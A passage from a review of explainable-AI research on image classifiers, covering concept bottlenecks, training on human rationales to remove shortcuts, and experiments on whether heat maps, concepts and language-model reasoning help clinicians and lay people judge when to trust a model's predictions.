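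This matters most in medicine, where checking labels takes an expert and automatic labels have performed worst, and less for concepts like "red" or "has wings", which anyone can check on a few dozen photographs. On skin lesions, the label-free bottleneck was almost 10 percentage points less accurate than the linear probe. Skin lesions were also the hardest of AnyBottle's six image tasks. It needed 135 features to reach 90% of its own final accuracy on them, compared with at most 27 on three sets of everyday photographs.

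A hospital that wants to use such a model therefore still needs experts to label concepts in a separate set of test images, so that it can check the model's concept scores. Accurate diagnoses don't show that these scores are right, since the bird classifier identified species well even though its concept scores were no better than chance.

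## What does training on human explanations change?

Training on human explanations usually changes a network's heat maps, but changes its decisions less reliably. In the earliest tests, penalising sensitivity to the wrong pixels completely removed an artificial shortcut. In later tests on X-rays and several kinds of shortcut, better-looking heat maps often didn't come with better decisions. Using the same human markings to alter the training images has worked better.

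### The right-reasons loss

Unlike a concept label, a rationale marks the region of an image that should, or should not, decide the class, and explanation-guided training uses rationales in addition to class labels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wrote the markings as a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. They then trained networks to minimise

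L = −Σ_n log p_n,correct + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term, "right answers", is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second, "right reasons", measures how sharply the sum of the log probabilities over all classes k responds to a small change in pixel d. Multiplying by A_nd keeps only the pixels that someone marked as irrelevant. The third term is the usual penalty on large weights θ_i.

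In the earlier two-pixel classifier, annotating the hospital's marker as irrelevant would break the tie between the rules, because only the marker's weight w_m would add to the second term. If p is the probability of one of the two classes, the gradient in that term is (1 − 2p)w_m, or −0.98w_m when p is 0.99. If the term used the gradient of the probability itself, p(1 − p)w_m, that value would be only 0.0099w_m, so confident predictions would almost eliminate the penalty. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

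Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding large ones on relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Choosing λ₁ is also difficult, because accuracy on held-out images is a poor guide if those images contain the same shortcut. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

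### Grey patches and coloured corners

Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the patch's brightness is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 0 comes with a white patch and a 9 with a dark one. In the test images, the brightness is random.

Ross and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers that classified 96% of ordinary test digits correctly. When they trained it on the digits with patches instead, its accuracy was 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. After they marked the patches as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. A network that still relied on the patches could not have reached that accuracy, so the penalty had changed its decisions as well as its explanations. The conditions were ideal, however,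 because the markings covered the whole shortcut and nothing else.

Another test used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to tell the classes apart, but a network trained on class labels alone learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included marked images. With weaker penalties or fewer markings, the network often used a mixture of the two rules.

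The penalty can thus steer training toward one of several rules that fit the labels equally well, but someone has to know which rule to reject. Ross and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require knowing this in advance. They trained a network, marked the pixels with its largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another network, and repeated the process to give an expert several networks to choose from. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover ordinary accuracy, but some later networks began to use the patches again.

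### Correcting a network through its explanations

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) had a person mark wrong reasons in a repeated exchange with a program. The program chooses an image and shows the person the network's prediction and a heat map. The person corrects the label if necessary and marks any highlighted parts that should not matter. The program then retrains the network and chooses another image. The most useful corrections are for images that the network classifies correctly for the wrong reason, since checking only its answers would not reveal the problem.

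The program can apply a correction through the right-reasons penalty or through counterexamples. A counterexample is a copy of the image that keeps the same label but has the marked part randomised or replaced. If the same picture of a shoe appears with several different grey patches, the patch no longer predicts "shoe". Counterexamples work for any classifier, including those without usable gradients.

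Test accuracy without corrections was 48% on pictures of clothing with grey patches like those in Decoy MNIST. One counterexample per training image raised it to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty. The experiment used a program in place of a person, and its corrections were always perfect.

Schramowski and colleagues ran a more realistic test, on plant disease. They used a camera that records many wavelengths to photograph small discs of sugar beet leaf on a nutrient gel, some of them infected with a fungus. A network distinguished healthy from infected samples with a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) of 99%. Heat maps suggested that it recognised the infected samples by the gel, whose reflectance did differ between the two groups.

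A biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They penalised gradients in the last convolutional layer, the one that Grad-CAM uses. The heat maps moved to the leaf, often to the disease spots, and accuracy fell to 95%. The researchers then replaced the background in the test images to see whether the network still needed it:

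| New background | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the old background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The penalty made the network less dependent on the gel. It worked less well for a network trained on ordinary colour photographs. That network still used the background to some extent at every penalty setting the researchers tried. Those photographs contain less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in place of the background.

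The researchers applied the biologist's one general judgment to every image, so the test gives little evidence of how many rounds of correction a real user would need. The method also assumes that the heat maps are faithful and the person's corrections are right.

### Correcting with altered images

Heat maps show only locations in an image, so they can't reveal that a network relies on an object's size. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) therefore shows the teacher a counterfactual image, a version of the original altered so that the classifier changes its answer.

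One of their tasks came from toxicity testing and used microscope images of follicles, the small sacs that hold egg cells, in rat ovaries. Biologists distinguish early from growing follicles by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. If an image generator enlarges an early follicle without changing its cell layers and the classifier switches to "growing", the teacher rejects the switch. The program then adds the enlarged follicle to the training data with its original label, "early", retrains the classifier, and generates new counterfactuals. The teacher needs to know the biology but doesn't need to suspect in advance that the classifier relies on size.

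Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for images with and without the shortcut feature in each class, and averaged the four results. They compared their method with RR-ClArC, which penalises gradients in a hidden layer and received perfect information about which images contained the shortcut:

| Task | Shortcut | Original network | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
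| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of follicle | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The gains are large, but in most of the experiments the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A person acted as teacher only for the squares, where the feedback also helped. Bender and colleagues therefore show what correct feedback can do, but not how well a pathologist could provide it. With random feedback, the classifier did no better than guessing. The results also depended on the image generator, and three older generators gave no improvement on the cancer images.

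After retraining, new counterfactuals tended to change the relevant feature, such as the cell layers instead of the follicle's size. These counterfactuals are better evidence of which features the network uses than a heat map, because the altered images change its classification. They still don't identify what any hidden unit represents.

### X-rays with better heat maps and worse predictions

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence against its starting assumption that poor heat maps are a reliable sign of shortcuts. If they were, training that corrected the maps should also help a classifier at a new hospital.

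The first medical task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from two sources. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test data 90% came from the other. The rationale was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where differences between the sources were visible. The second task was to recognise pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-rays, and the rationales were boxes around the affected areas.

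The researchers compared the right-reasons loss with several other uses of the same rationales. The simplest trained the network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the marked region. GradMask penalises gradients outside the region, like the right-reasons loss, but uses the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff adds the penalty

λ ‖h(x_masked) − h(x)‖

where h(x) is the hidden representation of the full image and h(x_masked) that of the shuffled version. It pushes the network to represent both in the same way, and so to ignore what lies outside the region. The table gives the AUROC on the test data and the overlap (IoU) between the input-gradient map and the marked region:

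| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right-reasons loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The ordinary pneumonia network did worse than guessing because the test data reversed the shortcut it had learned. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, though the overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than chance. On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but shuffling gave the highest AUROC without improving the overlap. The right-reasons loss did not help in either task.

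Individual numbers in the table are uncertain because some results varied widely between training runs and the researchers deliberately made the shortcuts very strong. The lack of a consistent link between the two measures is harder to dismiss. The measures were linked in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and ignore a box in the corner, so testing only artificial images would have made researchers too optimistic about heat maps.

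Viviano and colleagues suggest that a filter the network learns from the marked region may also respond to similar patterns outside it. At test time the network receives the whole image, so those patterns can still affect its answer. A rationale also can't exclude a shortcut inside the marked region. For instance, the direction of the X-rays might change how the lungs look, in which case a box around the lungs would contain both the disease and the shortcut.

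The rationales could also worsen performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When pneumonia was equally common in both directions, ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60.

### Penalties on explanations or changes to the images?

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared different uses of a rationale under controlled conditions. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The rationale was the exact outline of the clothing, and the researchers tested four ways of using it:

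| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The network must classify the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | The network must give all classes equal probability when the object is covered |
| Invariance | A penalty on the share of the heat map outside the object |
| Alignment | A penalty on differences between the heat map and the object's outline |

The researchers measured accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts. Invariance and Alignment, which act on explanations, increased the share of the heat map on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which acts on the training images, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but had a smaller effect on the heat maps. The researchers chose the strength of each objective based on accuracy on this same kind of test, so these gains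 are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by giving them the object alone and the shortcut alone. Of the four objectives, Sufficiency most reliably shifted a convolutional network's reliance from the shortcut to the object, especially when the shortcut was a patch or a background that strongly predicted the class. It worked less well for the colour cast, because cutting out a tinted shirt doesn't remove the tint. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining all four objectives was not consistently better than Sufficiency alone.

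The improvement in the heat maps also depended partly on which explanation method was used in training. The penalties acted on input gradients, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are also computed from input gradients. It carried over less well to LIME, SHAP and maps made by covering parts of the image.

The explanations also did not reliably become more faithful. In one case with a strong patch shortcut, the combined objectives improved accuracy and the position of the heat map, and made the network rely more on the object. But when the researchers removed pixels in the order the map ranked them, the map predicted the effect on the network's answer less well than before. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had shifted the map towards the object more than it had shifted the decision.

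Ross and colleagues had completely removed a patch shortcut by penalising gradients, so such penalties can work. Their network was much smaller, and they penalised the size of the gradients, whereas Invariance penalises the heat map's share outside the object. The newer study shows that success on Decoy MNIST can't be assumed in larger networks, but it doesn't test whether the original penalty, with its much larger weight, would have done better on the same images.

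### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

An input gradient describes only what happens after a very small change. Suppose a hospital's marker is either absent (x_m = 0) or present (x_m = 1), and two hidden units compute

g(x_m) = ReLU(4x_m − 1) − ReLU(4x_m − 3)

Without the marker, both units are inactive and g is 0. With it, g is 3 − 1 = 2. The marker can therefore decide the class, but the gradient is zero in both cases. When the marker is absent, a slight brightening activates neither unit, and when it is present, the slopes of 4 and −4 cancel. The function rises only between 0.25 and 0.75, where there are no training images. The right-reasons penalty would therefore be zero even for a network that relied completely on the marker. In Decoy MNIST, the patches had ten different shades, so a similar function would have needed many flat steps, which may have made it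 harder to learn.

A penalty on the heat map's share outside the object has another gap. Let x₁ and x₂ be neighbouring pixels on the object that almost always have the same brightness, and let the score be

s = x_m + 4(x₁ − x₂)

The absolute gradients are 1 for the marker and 4 for each object pixel, so 89% of the heat map lies on the object. Yet the contributions of the two object pixels cancel out, so the marker alone determines the score. Replacing each 4 with 50 would put 99% of the map on the object without making the network any less dependent on the marker.

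These examples are constructed, and nobody has shown that trained networks use these particular tricks. But there is evidence that a heat map can be trained much like a separate output. In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) showed that computing one common type of heat map is equivalent to running a second network that shares its weights with the classifier. When they trained the maps to match exact outlines of objects, the maps became competitive with those of networks designed to draw such outlines, and the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They were not studying shortcuts, so their result doesn't show whether the classifier still based its decisions on the same features.

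Dembinsky and colleagues relate the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Agreement between heat maps and rationales may be informative for an ordinary network, but less so for one trained to produce that agreement.

Counterexamples close both gaps. If a training image appears with and without the marker under the same label, a network that uses g or s gives the two versions different scores, and the ordinary classification loss penalises the error. Because this correction acts on the network's outputs, it doesn't depend on a faithful heat map. But someone has to identify the shortcut, and an image editor has to be able to change it without changing anything else.

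### Clicks, gaze and similarity judgments

People can also show how they see images without marking anything as right or wrong. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from an online game in which players uncovered the parts of a photograph that they thought would help a partner recognise the object. The game produced maps of important regions for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. The researchers added a loss term that penalises differences between a network's input gradients and these maps at several levels of detail.

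Training on human explanations raised a vision transformer's agreement with the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the agreement between groups of people, and improved its classification accuracy by 4%. The agreement score uses the same gradients that the training adjusted, so a higher score alone shows only that the model's explanations are more plausible.

Fel and colleagues found better evidence of a change in behaviour in a separate experiment. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important pixels were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy followed the human pattern more closely than the original's did, although the training loss did not require this. The study did not test whether people could understand the network's features or predict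 its mistakes.

Clicks can also be a by-product of ordinary labelling. *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) repeated the labelling of ImageNet and recorded where workers clicked when they selected a picture. The clicks landed on the object about 83% of the time. Training networks to predict the click position as an extra task raised the accuracy of a large vision transformer from 81.6% to 82.5%, but raised ResNet-50's only from 77.4% to 77.5%. In two further comparisons, predicting random positions produced between a third and a little over half of the gain, so part of the benefit did not depend on where people clicked. The networks also became slightly better at locating objects, which is weak evidence that they relied more on the object.

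Eye tracking could supply similar maps from radiologists as they work, but Han and colleagues note that the equipment is costly and intrusive. Gaze is also ambiguous evidence of a radiologist's reasoning, because a radiologist may look at a shadow for a long time and decide it is harmless, or glance briefly at an obvious fracture.

Human supervision can also take the form of similarity judgments, which don't refer to image regions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used judgments from people who saw three images and chose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted one model to imitate these choices, used it to judge many ImageNet triplets, and trained other networks on its judgments. This avoided collecting millions of human answers, though any mistakes in the first model could pass to the others.

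Before the training, one ordinary vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the networks matched the majority human choice 66–69% of the time, up from 36–57%. In tests with one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks often misclassify.

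Muttenthaler and colleagues present this as a step towards more interpretable systems, but these results measure only accuracy and agreement with people. Rotating a network's representation preserves the distances between images, so a network could agree with people on every triplet and still have units that match no nameable property.

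## Do explanations help people judge when to trust a classifier?

Explanations often make people more likely to follow a classifier, but only a few experiments show people getting better at catching its mistakes. The classifiers in these experiments were usually right, so following them more often was enough to raise people's average accuracy. The best evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes comes from experiments that gave members of the public explanations based on named concepts, though the help was partial.

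### Following and overruling

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor working alone is right about 70. With the classifier's help, she could reach 80 in two very different ways:

| | Correct where the model is right (80 patients) | Correct where the model is wrong (20 patients) | Total |
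|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Follows selectively | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Always follows | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Average accuracy is the same in the last two rows. But the doctor who always follows the classifier contributes nothing, and she misjudges 14 patients whom she would have judged correctly alone. An experiment on reliance therefore has to report people's accuracy separately for cases where the classifier is right and cases where it is wrong. It also needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation, because otherwise the benefit of the prediction can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

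### Marked regions and similar cases

An experiment published in 2024 gave 220 US physicians eight chest X-rays each. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. After looking at an X-ray, they saw advice from a supposed AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions behind the advice. Others saw a typical past X-ray with the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so they were probably cleaner than real ones. The physicians' accuracy was:

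| | Marked regions | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Over all cases, physicians who saw marked regions made the correct diagnosis about 76% of the time, compared with about 71% for those who did not. This difference came entirely from cases where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, physicians in both groups missed the diagnosis about three times in four. The small difference between the groups in these cases was not significant, but there were too few cases to rule out a modest effect. For one patient with a collapsed lung, 97% of physicians gave the correct diagnosis after correct advice, but only 26% did when the advice was pneumonia.

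The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice. Physicians did this faster when the explanation marked regions of the image, whether or not the advice was correct. They rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful, so their ratings did not reveal this difference.

The system also displayed a confidence level, which the researchers had picked at random between 65% and 94%, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Yet when the advice was right, marked regions helped non-radiologists more than similar cases did only if the displayed confidence was high, and helped radiologists more only if it was low.

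No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can rank the two explanations but can't show that either is better than the advice alone.

### Heat maps that revealed a bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned clinicians in 13 US states to see model predictions with or without heat maps. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one.

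Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw the standard model's predictions and heat maps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not prevent the drop, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). If both figures held in practice, the harm would cancel the gain once about 28% of predictions were biased.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians saw this evidence but did not use it, so the usual complaint about heat maps, that they are unfaithful to the model, can't explain the result. Similarly, the participants who saw a dog classifier's shortcut highlighted failed to reject the classifier.

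Other studies with doctors give little reason to expect better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 such studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. When the heat maps led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. In a separate experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical scores. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work, they did not change their diagnoses.

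Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations protect doctors from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Thirty-three studies explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. More trust is an improvement only when the predictions are correct, so those 24 results are weak evidence of appropriate reliance.

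### Concepts that people can inspect and edit

A concept bottleneck model should be easier to overrule, because a person can compare each predicted concept with the image. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this in two studies of people recruited online. In one, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, and in the other, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent.

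Everyone classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. One group worked alone. Another saw the model's label, and a third saw the label with six concepts, such as "striped chest", each displayed as detected or not detected. The last group could also intervene by switching concepts on or off and watching the label change. The results for birds were:

| | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
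|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| Editable concepts, without people who never edited | 86% | 91% | 65% |

The values marked "about" follow from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by up to 5 points.

Both groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while the label-only group was not. But the concept groups' lead of 3 or 4 points over the label-only group was not statistically significant.

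The last column looks much less encouraging than the first. On the birds the model got wrong, people did best without any help, and those who could see the concepts but not edit them seem to have done no better than those who saw only the model's label. Letting people edit the concepts seems to have recovered part of the loss. However, none of the differences between groups in this column was statistically significant, since each person saw only two such birds.

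People mostly edited in the right places. They changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. They were right about 88% of the birds for which they edited any concepts and 79% of the others.

In this group, 30 of 86 people never edited anything. Excluding them raises accuracy to 86%, which is only just significantly higher than in the label-only group (p = 0.049). But the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned, and people who bother to edit may also look at birds more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that such diligence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because excluding non-editors from the email study brought no such gain. This is reasonable, but diligence could matter more for unfamiliar sparrows than for emails. Asking everyone to check the concepts before answering would be a cleaner test.

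Another distortion probably made the model's help look smaller than it was. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people who took the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the people who failed those checks had been working alone. The people who remained in the group working alone may have been unusually attentive.

The email study gave weaker results. People were 76% accurate alone, 81% with the label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts, so all the forms of help did about equally well. People were about as accurate on emails where they edited the concepts (82%) as on emails where they did not (83%). But this study also gives the most direct evidence that an explanation can help people judge when to rely on a model. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, and people who saw only the label were right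 55% of the time (p = 0.047). The bird study shows no sign of this effect, so the email result needs to be replicated.

In both studies, people who edited gave the model lower ratings than label-only users did on whether it was better than a human novice. Bogani and colleagues treat this as a possible loss of trust, but the lower ratings may be more accurate, since the model is wrong one time in five.

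### Dermatologists and melanoma

Doctors have also tested explanations based on concepts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. They first saw each image with only the classifier's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with the diagnosis, a description of the telltale feature in dermatologists' terms, and its location.

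When dermatologists saw explanations along with the classifier's prediction, their average accuracy over the two classes rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small but statistically significant gain over seeing the prediction alone. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, and the gain did not vary with experience. An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the older system showed too many explanations, including some in which the classifier had low confidence. The newer system showed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

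The dermatologists could have made this gain without getting better at judging when to trust the classifier. The classifier was right on 86.5% of the researchers' test images, so a dermatologist could improve just by agreeing with it more often. There are signs of this in the eye-tracking data, where dermatologists agreed with the classifier in 85.5% of 753 readings without explanations and in 87.4% with them. The dermatologists also always saw the predictions without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the same images a second time.

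The classifier also predicts the diagnosis and the features in parallel, as the driving network did with actions and reasons, so a correct description doesn't show what the diagnosis is based on.

### Step-by-step text from language models

Language models that accept images can write out their reasons, which lets a doctor check an argument instead of a coloured area. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

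Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model support a narrower conclusion:

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses |
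|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses compared with the list, but didn't reduce it at all compared with the plain diagnosis. Its advantage over the plain diagnosis came from participants agreeing more often with right answers, and from GPT-4 giving more right answers when it reasoned step by step.

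The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between reasoning (94.0%) and the plain diagnosis (89.6%). This comparison leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most, so it may understate the benefit of reasoning.

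Radiologists also paid little attention to errors in the reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty step-by-step explanation, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was sound. This did no harm here because the diagnoses were right, but radiologists who were checking the explanations should have hesitated more when they were faulty.

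In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions with the help of a model. Participants saw either a plain prediction with its confidence, or a prediction supported by similar images, a heat map or text from a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

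Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that text explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right, the largest gain from any explanation, but lowered it when the model was wrong. Experienced physicians were much harder to mislead. Both groups did worse on the model's mistakes if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), another online study, also found improved accuracy alongside false reliance, this time among physicians. Medical training evidently reduces false reliance but does not eliminate it.

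### Which tasks, concepts and users benefited

Benefits were more likely when people were unsure of the answer but could check the reasons. Sparrows met both conditions, since most people don't know the species but can see whether a throat is white. People were more often sure of their answers about emails, giving the highest possible confidence rating 25% of the time, compared with 12% for birds, so many had less reason to consult the model. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were also harder to check because they were matters of opinion. Working independently, two of the researchers who labelled the emails agreed on 74% of the concept values, compared with 90% for the birds.

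The bird concepts were easier to check than those in an ordinary dataset. Bogani and colleagues used only six, chose photographs in which all of them were visible, and corrected the labels by hand. With the usual species-level labels, the model might predict features that a user couldn't see in the photograph.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis, participants in the bird task who could only view the concepts seemed less willing to accept a correct label as concept errors increased, while those who could edit them showed no such tendency. The effect was small and uncertain. If it is real, explanations from a model that predicts labels well but concepts poorly, such as the label-free bird classifier whose concept scores were no better than chance, could be worse than no explanation for users who take the concepts seriously.

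Users need enough knowledge to check a reason and must make the effort to do so. The skin study shows what happens when they lack the knowledge, and the third of participants who never edited a concept show that offering a tool does not ensure that people use it. Some designs therefore try to make people compare alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and another in which 16 saw similar past cases. Accuracy improved in both. Both groups were small, though, and similar cases gave no clear protection in the much larger chest X-ray experiment.

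It is still unclear whether editing concepts helps doctors. Bogani and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which dermatology experts could correct a concept bottleneck model. The study had no comparison group that worked alone or saw only the label, so it can't show whether the experts gained anything from the concepts.
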